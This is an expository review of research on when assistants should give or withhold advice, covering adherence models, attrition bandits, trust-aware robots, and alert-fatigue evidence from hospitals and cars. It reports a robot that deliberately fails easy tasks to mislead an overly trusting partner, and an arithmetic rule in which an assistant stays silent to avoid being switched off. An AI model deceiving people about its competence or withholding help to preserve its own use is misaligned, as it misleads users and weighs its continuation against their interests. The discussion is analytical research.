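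If the machine starts out knowing nothing about the task or the person, the number of practice runs that is enough to guarantee a good policy grows with the fifth power of the length of a run. Doubling the length therefore multiplies that number by 32, though the machine may need fewer runs in practice.

### Advice that people follow only some of the time

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, leave out the price and ask what a system should recommend to someone who follows only a share θ of its recommendations. They call the person's existing habits the baseline policy. What she actually does is a mixture:

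actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × baseline policy

In a field experiment, merchants overrode 71.24% of a tool's recommendations, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. A system that assumes people will follow all its recommendations can recommend a plan that works only if they carry out every step.

Their main example has five states and can stand for a choice of treatment. A doctor normally prescribes an established treatment, which leads to a good outcome worth 1 in every later period. A new treatment brings an extra 0.1 early on and leads to the same good outcome if she follows it up correctly. But after the new treatment, her habitual next step leads to a permanent bad outcome, worth −1 in every period. The algorithm recommends the new treatment and the correct next step, and she follows each recommendation with probability θ. With a discount factor of 0.5, her habits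 alone give a total of 0.50, and the algorithm's recommendations give

0.50 + θ(θ − 0.95)

| Adherence | Total with the algorithm's recommendations | Total with her habits alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| 95% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.455 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.275 | 0.500 |

Below 95% adherence, the best plan is worse than no advice, because the doctor may accept the new treatment and then ignore the recommendation that makes it safe. The system should then recommend what she already does. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence strictly between 0 and 100%, there are problems in which this loss is arbitrarily large. In the problems they construct, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, and the closer the two weights are, the more a permanent bad outcome reduces the total reward.

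Partial adherence can also help. In a modified version of the example, the doctor's habitual next step after the new treatment is better than the algorithm's. At 50% adherence, the total is 0.775, compared with 0.55 if she always follows the algorithm and 0.50 if she never does. The algorithm recommends a good first step that she would not otherwise have taken, and she sometimes corrects its poor second step.

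To use this model, a designer needs to know the user's habits as well as their adherence, because the user will mix the advice with those habits. In the first version of the example, overestimating adherence does more harm than underestimating it. If the designer assumes 97% when the truth is 90%, the system recommends the new treatment and loses 0.045. If the designer assumes 90% when the truth is 97%, the system keeps the old treatment and misses a gain of 0.019. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also show that a designer who knows only a lower limit for adherence can get the best guaranteed result by planning for that limit, so a low estimate is safer here.

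They cite a practical use of the idea in the Chinese retailer Alibaba's warehouses. Researchers changed the recommended box size for orders on which workers would probably overrule the system. This cut non-adherence by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. In the basic model, however, adherence stays the same no matter how many useless recommendations the system makes. The model therefore gives a reason to change what the system recommends, but not to save the user's attention.

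### Users who leave for good

In a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial, a system repeatedly chooses among options without knowing how rewarding each one is. In most versions, its choices affect the rewards but not how long the interaction lasts. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) lets the choices affect both.

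Their system recommends categories of items, such as sports articles, to one user after another. Each user has a hidden type. She clicks on a recommendation with probability P. If she clicks, the system receives a reward of 1 and she stays. If she does not, she leaves forever with probability Λ. Both probabilities depend on her type and the category. The system is designed to maximise the number of clicks before she leaves.

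If all users are of the same type and the system always recommends one category, a short calculation gives the expected number of clicks as

P / ((1 − P)Λ)

This is the chance that a user clicks divided by the chance that the user leaves. Suppose users click on one category 60% of the time but leave after half of their refusals. They click on another 50% of the time but leave after one refusal in ten. The formula gives 3 clicks for the more popular category and 10 for the less popular one.

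When there are several types of user, the best choice can change during a session. In Ben-Porat and colleagues' example, the system does not know which of two types it is serving, and every refusal ends the session.

| | Type x (40% of users) | Type y (60% of users) |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on category 1 | 50% | 28% |
| Clicks on category 2 | 40% | 39% |

A myopic system recommends category 2, because its average chance of a click is 39.4%, compared with 36.8% for category 1. The optimal policy starts the same way but switches to category 1 after iteration 7. By then, a user who is still there is slightly more likely to be of type x. Switching gains only roughly a hundred-thousandth of a click per user over always recommending category 2. The example proves that no fixed choice is optimal, but not that planning matters much in practice.

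Ben-Porat and colleagues then suppose the system has to learn all the probabilities from its users. They measure its regret, the total number of clicks it loses compared with the best policy. When all users share a type, or when there are two types and two categories, their algorithms keep regret to about the square root of the number of users, apart from logarithmic factors. The average loss per user therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of users grows. But the system learns partly by making recommendations that drive people away, so early users get worse recommendations and later users benefit from what it learned.

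Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences*, consider a system that already knows how each type behaves, but not which type it is serving. A single dislike ends the session. If p is the chance that the user likes the next item, given what the system believes about her, the value of a plan is

V = p × (1 + V′)

where V′ is the value of the rest of the plan after the system has updated its belief. In their example, half of the users are of each type, and a myopic system does far worse than the optimal one.

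| System always recommends | Likes per type-1 user | Likes per type-2 user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 2 (myopic) | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Category 1 (optimal) | 19.0 | 0.1 | 9.6 |

The optimal policy more than doubles the average by driving away 90% of type-2 users with its first recommendation. Penalizing departures therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will try to keep everyone. A public assistant with this objective could neglect the people who are harder for it to help. Choosing this policy also requires knowing the mix of users. If fewer than about 21% are type 1, always recommending category 1 gives a lower average than always recommending category 2.

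In both models, users leave because an item did not appeal to them, and the system has to recommend something in every round. Users can also leave because an assistant is too insistent. Johari and Schmit (2018), in *Learning with Abandonment*, consider a system that chooses how much pressure x to put on a user, for instance how many notifications to send. More pressure brings more reward, but the user leaves for good once x exceeds her hidden limit.

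One might expect the system to start gently and increase the pressure until it finds the limit. Johari and Schmit prove that if each user's limit is fixed, one constant level of pressure is best, and it maximises

r(x)(1 − F(x))

where r(x) is the reward and F(x) is the share of users whose limit is below x. The discount factor has no effect. Creeping upwards is pointless because the system finds the limit only by crossing it, and then the user has gone. If the reward equals x and limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best level is 0.5. Half of the users leave at once and the other half never leave.

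The answer changes if a user's patience varies from one occasion to the next. The system should then maximise

r(x)(1 − F(x)) / (1 − γ(1 − F(x)))

With the same rewards and limits and γ at 0.9, the best level falls to about 0.24, because a user who tolerates one notification no longer necessarily tolerates the next. A designer who mistakes changeable patience for a fixed trait would choose 0.5 and get about a fifth less than the best possible total. A designer who mistakes fixed patience for changeable patience would choose 0.24 and get about a quarter less than the best possible total in that case.

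People usually ignore a notification before they turn notifications off, so models of this kind can treat disuse as an early sign of deactivation. When the system in Johari and Schmit's model learns from such signals, it searches for the user's limit but stops before finding it exactly, because further tests are too risky. It starts more cautiously if users are likely to leave without warning and future rewards count for a lot. *Sequential Choice Bandits with Feedback for Personalizing users' experience* (2021) adds a hidden amount of remaining patience for each user.

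### Trust as a hidden state

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that considers a person's trust in it when planning, although it cannot observe that trust. The robot and the person clear a table together. When the robot reaches for an object, the person either lets it continue or moves the object herself. The team scores points as follows.

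| Outcome | Water bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers collected usable data from 222 people online, who rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each step. They fitted a rule of the form

next trust = a × current trust + b + noise

with separate values of a and b for success, failure and intervention. They combined this with a model of when people step in, and solved the result as a POMDP. The robot's reward is the team's score, so trust counts only through its effect on that score.

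A myopic robot starts with the wine glass, which is worth the most, and people who don't yet trust it step in. The planning robot moves the bottles first and tries to move the glass once it estimates that people trust it enough. In experiments with 201 people online and 20 with a real robot, participants stepped in significantly less often with the planning robot.

The robot never failed in those experiments, but if it often drops the glass, more trust can do harm. Under the table's points, letting it try is worth 3 − 12q, where q is its chance of failure, so the person should step in when q exceeds 25%. Chen and colleagues found that a robot facing an overly trusting partner may deliberately fail with the bottles so that she steps in when it reaches for the glass. This protects the glass by misleading her about how well the robot handles bottles.

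The trust model and Steyvers and Mayer's model differ on easy successes. In the trust model, a person's trust rises when the robot moves a bottle she could have moved herself, whereas in Steyvers and Mayer's model, correct but redundant advice lowers engagement. Both could be right for their own settings, because moving the bottle saves the person some work and a warning about a wall she has already seen does not. Building trust also takes little extra effort in the bottle task, since someone has to move the bottles anyway and only the order changes.

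A planner of this kind needs an accurate model of how success and failure change a person's trust, and how trust affects what the person does. If it overestimates trust, it reaches for the glass too early and the person steps in, which loses the team three points. If it learned from people who forgive a dropped bottle, it may fail on purpose with someone who then steps in for every remaining object.

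### Weighing the gain against the risk of being switched off

Simple arithmetic connects these models, although none of the papers states the result in this form. Let g be the present gain from speaking, ρ the switch-off risk (the added probability that speaking makes the user deactivate the assistant), and V the value of the use that would then be lost. The assistant should speak only if

g > ρ × V

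Suppose a warning would prevent 0.05 errors on average but add 0.001 to the chance that the user switches the assistant off for good. She has 2,000 decisions ahead of her, and the assistant would prevent 0.03 errors on each, so V is 2,000 × 0.03 = 60 errors. The expected loss from the warning is 0.001 × 60 = 0.06 errors. This is more than the 0.05 errors the warning would prevent, so the assistant should stay silent.

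If she would switch it back on after 100 decisions, V is 100 × 0.03 = 3, the expected loss falls to 0.003, and the assistant should speak. If some users return after 100 decisions and the rest never do, silence is better only when more than about 82% never return. Whether people come back can therefore matter as much as how often they leave. *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment* (Yang, Liu and Ying, 2022) models users who may leave temporarily and whose risk of leaving depends on the current item and on past experience. Its algorithms try uncertain items more often after the user liked an item, and less often after she disliked one.

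The discount factor can also reverse the answer, because a planner with a short horizon can account for switching off and still give it almost no weight. At 0.95, the value that Steyvers and Mayer use, the 2,000 later decisions are together worth only 0.57 errors, and the expected loss is about 0.0006. The assistant would then speak even if the user never came back. It would stay silent only with a discount factor above about 0.9998.

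The models differ in which parts of the rule they include.

| Model | Present gain | Later loss |
|---|---|---|
| Price on each interruption | Benefit of the advice, allowing for the chance that the user wants or follows it | A price fixed in advance |
| Fixed adherence | Result of following only part of the advice | None caused by speaking |
| Permanent departure | Chance that the user likes the item | Chance of leaving × value of the remaining use |
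| Trust | Points the team can expect now | Effect of changed trust on later points, which can be a gain |

A fixed penalty of 0.06 would give the right answer at the start of the example, but it would soon be too high. When 1,000 decisions remain, V is 30 and the expected loss is 0.03, so the assistant should give a warning worth 0.05, but the fixed penalty would still prevent it.

V has to measure benefit to the user, not retention. It is zero if the assistant's later advice would do her no good, and negative if that advice would harm her.

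The switch-off risk ρ is hard to measure. In the example, silence is better only if ρ exceeds about 0.0008. 10,000 warnings would cause about ten extra deactivations at a risk of 0.001 and about five at 0.0005. Chance can move counts that small by two or three, and the designer also has to subtract the deactivations that would have happened without the warnings. *More Than Irrational* describes an assistant that estimated a simulated user's memory limit from fewer than 100 observed steps, but each of the user's actions gave it some evidence. A user can leave for good only once, so the assistant has to estimate her risk mostly from other people, who may be more or less patient than she is.

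A timed off switch would make the estimate less important. If the user could silence the assistant for the next 100 decisions instead of forever, the expected loss in the example would fall from 0.06 to 0.003. The assistant should then warn her even if doing so made her sixteen times as likely to silence it.

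## Experiments on when people turn an assistant off or stop taking its advice

Weighing a warning against the switch-off risk requires knowing how much each piece of advice raises the chance that users turn the assistant off, and how soon they turn it back on. Mayer and Steyvers designed an experiment in which people could turn the assistant off and back on. Other researchers have measured how often people still follow advice from an assistant that they can't turn off.

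### The turn-off experiment

In Mayer and Steyvers' experiment, 198 participants watched moving grids and judged which column produced the most black squares. The target column's rate of black squares differed from that of the other columns by 30% on the easiest trials, then 20%, 10%, and 1% on the hardest. Participants did ten trials at each level, some going from easy to hard and others from hard to easy.

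A control group had no assistant, and a second group could ask one for advice. Three other groups received unprompted pop-ups on every trial, a random half of trials, or the hardest half. The advice was right 80% of the time. If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 40 people.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a UC Irvine seminar announcement with an abstract of a talk on this work, calls the assistant "deliberately annoying". Help became available five seconds into a trial. When a pop-up appeared, participants had to wait six seconds before responding, and the advice took six more seconds to load. Participants who asked for advice waited twelve seconds for it.

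Participants were more likely to turn the assistant off when pop-ups had been frequent in recent trials, and more likely to turn it back on when the trials were hard. Mayer and Steyvers' statistical model of participants' behaviour reached an AUC of 0.82, which means that, given a random case where the event occurred and a random case where it did not, the model assigns the higher probability to the first case 82% of the time.

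The groups with an assistant gave fewer correct answers per minute than the control group. Mayer and Steyvers calculate that these participants would have done significantly better than the control group if they had used the advice in the most productive way. Instead, they took too much of it on easy trials and too little on hard ones.

The waiting times help explain how fairly accurate advice can lower this score. Suppose a participant averages two correct answers a minute, which is 0.2 in six seconds and 0.4 in twelve. Advice that is right 80% of the time makes up for a twelve-second delay only if she would be right less than 40% of the time alone. If she declines a pop-up, she still loses 0.2 of a correct answer, unless she can use the wait to study the grid.

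Turning the assistant off during ten easy trials would therefore save a participant a minute. This is sensible by the standard of the task, and it does harm only if she leaves the assistant off when the trials become hard.

Mayer reported in July 2026 that people were slow to return to helpful advice, which suggests that many do leave it off. Mayer's conference abstract describes an assistant that gave advice on all trials, on a random subset or on a complementary subset. These policies resemble the three pop-up conditions of 2025. The two accounts may describe the same experiment, although there is no statement of this in either, so they should not count as independent findings.

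No full paper on the experiment seems to have appeared by early October 2026, and the 2025 conference abstract by Steyvers and colleagues covers only the model. The written accounts give the direction of each effect but not its size. A designer would need to know how many pop-ups it takes to make one more person turn the assistant off, and how many trials pass before that person turns it back on.

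### Withholding financial advice

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports a larger and better documented experiment on how people respond when an assistant sometimes declines to advise. Wolczynski and colleagues preregistered the study, recording their plans before they collected the data. They recruited 600 people online and excluded those who failed checks for automated responses, attention or understanding of the instructions, which left 455 participants.

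Each participant made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Every decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message, and then kept or changed their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

Both groups received sound advice on the first two decisions. Over the next four, the AI twice showed the selective group only the message "No advice available" and twice told the control group to choose the other good option, whatever they had picked. On the last two decisions, which were the test, the AI always recommended a good option different from the participant's own choice, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

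| Perceived financial expertise | Advice on every decision | Advice withheld twice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted | +15.1 points |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted | −5.3 points |

The difference between the two rows is statistically significant (p = 0.016 with the researchers' controls). The fall among people with lower perceived expertise is not significant in the main analysis. It is significant in one check that adjusts for how readily participants had accepted advice earlier, which includes only the 228 people who gave a wrong answer before the treatment began.

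Averaged over all participants, the acceptance rate was 64.3% with constant advice and 64.4% with selective advice. A company that compared only these averages would conclude that withholding advice had no effect.

The difference between the table's two rows depends partly on the cutoff for expertise. The researchers counted people as experts if they averaged at least 3.67 out of 5 on three questions about their own financial skill. At two lower cutoffs, the difference was in the same direction but no longer significant. At higher cutoffs it grew, though the highest left only 30 experts. Participants' actual accuracy on the early decisions did not predict how they responded to selective advice, so their response seems to have depended on how competent they felt.

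Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to the mental effort of repeatedly comparing advice with one's own judgement. On a five-point scale, experts reported an average burden of 2.64 with constant advice and 2.14 with selective advice. The other participants averaged 2.81 in both conditions.

Reduced burden explains only part of the effect. The researchers estimate that it raised experts' acceptance by 2.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 6.2), out of a total rise of 15.1 points. They also measured burden after the decisions, so people who had found the advice easy to accept may have remembered the task as less tiring.

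Acceptance also fell over time in the experiment, although the advice was always sound. Among experts who had first chosen a bad option, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% under constant advice but rose from 60.6% to 67.2% under selective advice. The researchers conclude that withholding advice prevented a decline. The final gap between the groups is significant (p = 0.013), but the decline under constant advice is less certain (p = 0.082), and the whole analysis uses only 182 answers.

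The AI also contradicted control participants about three times in the first six decisions, compared with once in the selective group. Experts may have stopped listening because the AI kept questioning choices that were already good. The researchers tested this among the 55 experts in the control group and found no link between the number of disagreements and later acceptance of the AI's advice, but a moderate link could easily go undetected in a group of this size.

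Participants in the selective group were told that the AI would give advice when it judged its input beneficial, but the software withheld advice at random. This kept the quality of advice equal between the groups, but it meant the experiment did not test how people would respond if the AI withheld advice on the decisions where they didn't need it.

### Speaking only when the advice is likely to help

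Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested withholding an algorithm's advice in some cases. They recruited 1,096 participants through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated the risk, from 0% to 100%, that each defendant would violate the terms of their pretrial release. Participants gave their own estimate first, and in some cases then saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise theirs.

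The researchers trained the advice policy on 6,250 estimates that 250 people had made in an earlier experiment. The policy used the description of the defendant, the algorithm's estimate and the participant's own estimate to predict whether the algorithm was closer to the truth. It showed the participant the algorithm's estimate only when it predicted that the algorithm was closer. These predictions were right 74% of the time in the new experiment.

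| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Participants | Advice accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 258 | – | 0.719 |
| At random, about a third of the time | 200 | 68.3% | 0.755 |
| Always | 220 | 30.5% | 0.770 |
| When the learned policy chose, 37% of the time | 218 | 73.5% | 0.781 |
| Exactly when it was closer to the truth | 200 | 72.3% | 0.825 |

The score is 1 minus the squared error, averaged over all estimates, so a perfect forecaster would score 1. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. Acceptance means changing an initial estimate to match the algorithm's exactly.

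The learned policy gave better results than constant advice while giving advice in little more than a third of the cases. However, at the threshold the researchers used to label defendants high-risk, participants with the learned policy missed 51% of those who went on to violate their terms, compared with 42% under constant advice. They wrongly labelled 23% of the others as high-risk, compared with 38% under constant advice.

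Participants were much more willing to follow advice when they got it only some of the time (roughly 70%, compared with 30.5% when they always got it). Noti and Chen call this a "scarcity effect". However, the groups also differed in which cases they got advice on, and the researchers note that the experiment can't isolate the cause.

Better evidence comes from within the random group, where only chance determined how much advice each person saw. Those who saw more advice accepted it less often, with a correlation of −0.23. Noti and Chen calculate that this trend, extended to constant advice, would be enough to explain the whole gap. That is a long extrapolation, because if each case had a one-in-three chance of advice, nearly everyone in the group saw it on between 20% and 47% of cases.

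The learned policy in Noti and Chen's experiment had a myopic objective and didn't model the participant's future attention. It still stayed silent most of the time, because the algorithm's estimate often wasn't better than the person's own. An assistant that makes mistakes thus has a reason to withhold advice even if it ignores the future. This reason doesn't apply to Steyvers and Mayer's assistant, whose advice is never wrong. Noti and Chen didn't test an assistant that plans for later attention, so their experiment can't show how much more an assistant would gain by doing so.

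Constant advice also changed how people made their own estimates. Without advice, participants estimated the risk as zero in 10.5% of cases, and these estimates were more accurate than their average estimate. The algorithm never gave a zero. Participants who always saw its estimates almost stopped giving zeros, while those with the learned policy gave them 11.0% of the time.

### Help on request and help unasked

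An assistant can avoid giving redundant advice simply by waiting until the user asks for it. *To Solicit or Not to Solicit?* (Nair, Gressel and colleagues, 2025) compared advice given on request with unsolicited advice in a large randomised study. Participants who received advice only on request examined it more critically and were less likely to be deceived when it was misleading.

An assistant that waits to be asked works badly when people don't recognise that they need help. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, note that in earlier research on web surveys, often fewer than 10% of respondents used optional explanations. They built a system that estimated from skin conductance and mouse movements when a person was struggling with a factual question, and offered an explanation from a language model. In a study with 32 people, well-timed help raised accuracy from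 41% to 62%. Each participant also tried versions that offered help at random or at deliberately wrong moments, and they accepted help most often when it was well timed.

In *Oops, Not Now*, Li, Maram and colleagues (2026) gave ten people with computer science degrees an AI helper for a puzzle game about parallel programming. By default, the helper commented every time a player added a new link to the board, with no pause between comments. At least five of the ten minimised or abandoned it during play.

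Four players complained about the interruptions, and one said that comments arrived before he had finished his change. Several of the same players valued explanations they had asked for. But others found the content generic or repetitive, so the helper's faults went beyond timing. The study had ten participants, which is enough to identify some reasons people abandon a helper but too few to estimate how common those reasons are.

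In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) had 66 participants slide cars around a board to free a blocked one. Participants paid from a small budget for their time and the AI's moves. In one mode, they pressed a button for help. In the other, they chose beforehand how long they could sit idle before the AI stepped in, and any move reset the timer. They performed about equally well in both modes but viewed the AI more favourably with the timer.

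The game helper interrupted people who were busy, whereas the timer helped people who had stopped. The timer also followed a rule that the participants had set themselves. Either difference could explain why people welcomed the timer and resented the game helper, and these studies don't separate the two effects. In practice, an assistant that follows the user's own rule doesn't need to estimate her patience, which it can't observe.

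### Comparing the model with behaviour

Under Steyvers and Mayer's rules, a user's engagement changes according to whether she was right and whether she would have been right without the assistant. Participants in the experiments on financial advice and on judging defendants never learned whether they had been right, but their acceptance of advice still varied with how much they received. They must have been responding to something else, such as their own sense of whether the advice was useful or the effort of considering it.

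Mayer and Steyvers found that frequent recent pop-ups predicted switching off, whereas in the model the number of messages matters only through how many are redundant. Because the trials came in order of difficulty, the group with advice on the hardest half saw all its pop-ups in one run, when help was most valuable. In the model, advice that prevents a mistake raises engagement, but if frequency itself drives people away, some in this group should also have turned the assistant off.

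Mayer's 2026 abstract emphasizes relevance more, reporting that advice people see as irrelevant can prompt them to turn the assistant off. Frequency and relevance could both matter, since a pop-up on an easy trial is redundant and also adds to the number of messages. To separate the two causes, an experiment would have to vary the number of messages while keeping the share of redundant ones constant.

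The model can also produce a frequency effect of its own. Suppose an assistant speaks on a randomly chosen share f of decisions, to a user who is right with probability α alone. The rules then give a long-run engagement of

θ = (1 − α) / (1 − α + fα)

In Noti and Chen's experiment, participants' own estimates were at least as good as the algorithm's in about 57% of cases with random advice and 58% with constant advice. With these values for α, the predicted engagement is 69% when the assistant gives advice a third of the time and 42% when it always gives advice. The observed acceptance rates were 68% and 31%.

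The first figure fits the model surprisingly well, but probably by coincidence. In the model, rarer advice raises engagement because the user notices her mistakes when the assistant is silent and becomes more willing to listen. Noti and Chen's participants had no way to notice their mistakes. Without that rule in the model, engagement would settle at the same level however often the assistant spoke, though it would take longer to get there.

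The model uses the same rate for losing and regaining engagement, which is too optimistic given how slowly Mayer's participants came back. Returning may be harder than the model assumes after a user switches the assistant off, because the user can no longer see that its advice has become useful and has to decide to try it again.

A separate, slower recovery rate would represent part of this. For a user who is right half the time alone and receives constant advice, engagement that falls at a rate of 0.3 but recovers at 0.1 settles at 25%, and her accuracy settles at 62.5%. With equal rates, they settle at 50% and 75%. Redundant advice does more lasting damage when recovery is slower, which strengthens the case for withholding it.

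The financial experiment only partly supports the assumption that silence never lowers engagement. The self-described experts behaved roughly as the model predicts, but an assistant that stayed quiet to keep less confident users' attention could lose some of that attention. These users were already the most willing to accept advice.

A more accurate model would therefore need to include how competent the user believes she is, because that belief affects whether she accepts advice even before she has used the assistant. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. An assistant that treated every ignored recommendation as a sign of fatigue would misjudge such people. It might stop giving them advice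 to avoid tiring them, when in fact its advice had never had much influence on them.

The model also leaves out the user's time. Its only reward is a correct decision, so a declined pop-up on a hard trial carries no penalty, even though it used up six seconds in the turn-off experiment. Mayer and Steyvers planned to address both problems by putting their statistical model of participants' behaviour into the planner and maximising correct answers per minute over the long run. Mayer's 2026 abstract describes a planner of this type but reports no test of the resulting advice policy with people.

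### Limits of short paid tasks

The financial experiment took about fifteen minutes, and its main result comes from two decisions per person. People who use an assistant at work may see thousands of recommendations over several years. They may get used to the times it gives no advice, learn which warnings matter, or find a workaround. Their own ability can change too. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, describes research in which chess students who could get help on demand used it more and more and learned less.

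In one experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, participants asked for AI advice much less often when money depended on their answers. A study without such stakes could overstate how much help people want. Online workers also have a reason to finish quickly, which makes a six-second wait more irritating than it might be to someone checking a prescription. They lose little by ignoring good advice, while a doctor or driver who ignores it could cause serious harm.

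Most of these participants were not professionals in the tasks they performed. The financial experts were self-described, and the people who assessed defendants were not judges. Staff in a hospital or court would also have rules about when they may ignore or disable a system, and their colleagues would influence what they do.

Finally, an experiment of 40 trials can't show whether people leave for good. A participant who turns the assistant off on trial 15 and leaves it off through trial 40 might have turned it back on at trial 60, or never. In the earlier example with 2,000 decisions ahead, whether the assistant should speak depended on whether the person would eventually turn it back on.

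## Evidence from hospitals, cars, phones and code editors

Records of products in daily use can cover months or years, far longer than the laboratory tasks. Hospital software logs whether a clinician accepts or overrides each alert. Researchers at car dealerships can check whether drivers have left a warning switched on. Phone companies can see whether users open or block notifications, and code editors log which suggestions a programmer accepts.

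### Hospitals and clinics

Medical software shows an alert when, for example, a doctor orders a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy. The doctor can accept the alert or override it. Clinicians override most alerts, and many researchers blame alert fatigue, but they define the term in different ways.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for this fatigue. The first is overload, in which clinicians receive too much information to pick out what matters. The second is desensitisation, in which a particular alert loses its effect as clinicians keep seeing it. The researchers used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and 2013, which contained about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

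The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate (95% interval 18% to 40%). Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference to acceptance.

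If more reminders cause lower acceptance, adding one can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. The table below applies the 30% figure to an assumed acceptance rate of 20% at three reminders per visit.

| Reminders per visit | Acceptance rate | Reminders accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.6% | 57 |
| 3 | 20.0% | 60 |
| 4 | 14.0% | 56 |
| 5 | 9.8% | 49 |

The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit, close to the peak. But given the uncertainty in the 30% figure, the peak could be anywhere from two to five reminders. The study also compares different clinicians, and those with sicker patients receive more reminders and may have good reasons to reject more of them. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for the number of illnesses, but they could not check whether individual rejections were appropriate.

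One of their findings suggests a simple rule for withholding advice, which is to stop repeating rejected reminders. After a clinician had overridden a reminder for a patient, 88% of its repeats were also overridden, compared with 52% after a clinician had accepted it. A system could follow this rule without estimating anyone's attention.

To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65. They think it fell because many patients who came later had already been vaccinated elsewhere, and they concluded that the data did not support desensitisation.

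This result is ambiguous for Steyvers and Mayer's model. If clinicians' attention started fresh with each new reminder, acceptance should have fallen during the first months. If all alerts draw on a single engagement state, thousands of earlier alerts would have worn it down before the new reminder appeared, so acceptance would start low and stay low. Acceptance would also stay level if clinicians never tired of alerts.

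More recent override rates are close to 100%. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined the 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that prescribers at a large Alabama hospital received in 2023. The prescribers overrode 98.9% of all the alerts and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026) gives a similar rate, 98%, for 850,672 medication alerts of all kinds in 2023, from another vendor's software.

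Many of the allergy alerts in Alabama gave the prescriber little useful information. The prescribed drug was the same as the one in the allergy record in only 9.7% of cases; the other alerts concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% they had received it after a clinician recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely drop between 52% and 70% of the alerts, assuming that these patients tolerate the drug.

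However, prescribers don't seem to have checked each patient's history before overriding. If they had, they would have overridden more often when the patient had already taken the drug, but the rates were 98.9% for those patients and 98.8% for the others. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often see the alerts coming and pick a meaningless reason for the override. Dropping all alerts for patients who had already taken the drug would remove 70% of the alerts, but also 718 of the 1,074 that prescribers accepted (67%). Either those acceptances did little good or the filter would remove some useful warnings, and the override log doesn't show which.

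Clinicians respond very differently to some narrower alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers an alert for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain common painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024.

They also responded differently depending on the patient, accepting 70% of alerts for people with the slowest breakdown and 61% for those in between. They accepted 40% of alerts when the patient had already been prescribed a drug in this group and 96% when the patient had not. This is consistent with them reading the alert and weighing it against what they knew. The alert appeared only 612 times in 2024, so its rarity may have helped as much as its relevance.

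A hospital can also reserve interruptions for the more serious problems. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a specialist hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 0.99%. Reminders made up 42% of all alerts but accounted for only 1.3% of the prescriptions stopped, so the hospital could remove them and still stop nearly all the same prescriptions. The three rates don't show which format holds attention best, because the levels covered different kinds of error and a mandatory alert presumably leaves the doctor little choice.

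*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. In some of these hospitals, nurses had already found the number of alarms unsustainable, and staff deliberately disabled or avoided them.

### Cars

Drivers can turn many warning systems off. To see how many do, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, records the settings of cars that owners bring to dealerships for service. In its first survey, of 184 Hondas, about a third had their lane departure system on, while all but one had forward collision warning on, according to The Day's *Drivers often turn off lane departure systems out of irritation* (2017).

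These Hondas provide evidence that attention is specific, in Lee and See's sense. Almost none of the drivers who silenced the lane warnings also silenced the collision warnings. Many would have if their annoyance had spread to the whole car, as the single engagement state in Steyvers and Mayer's model implies. They could tell the two systems apart by what each warned about. A driver whose parking system beeps identically at a harmless wall and a hidden post has much less information for deciding which warnings matter.

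Later surveys found more lane systems switched on. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) compares the two most recent.

| Survey | Cars | Lane system on | Front crash prevention on |
|---|---|---|---|
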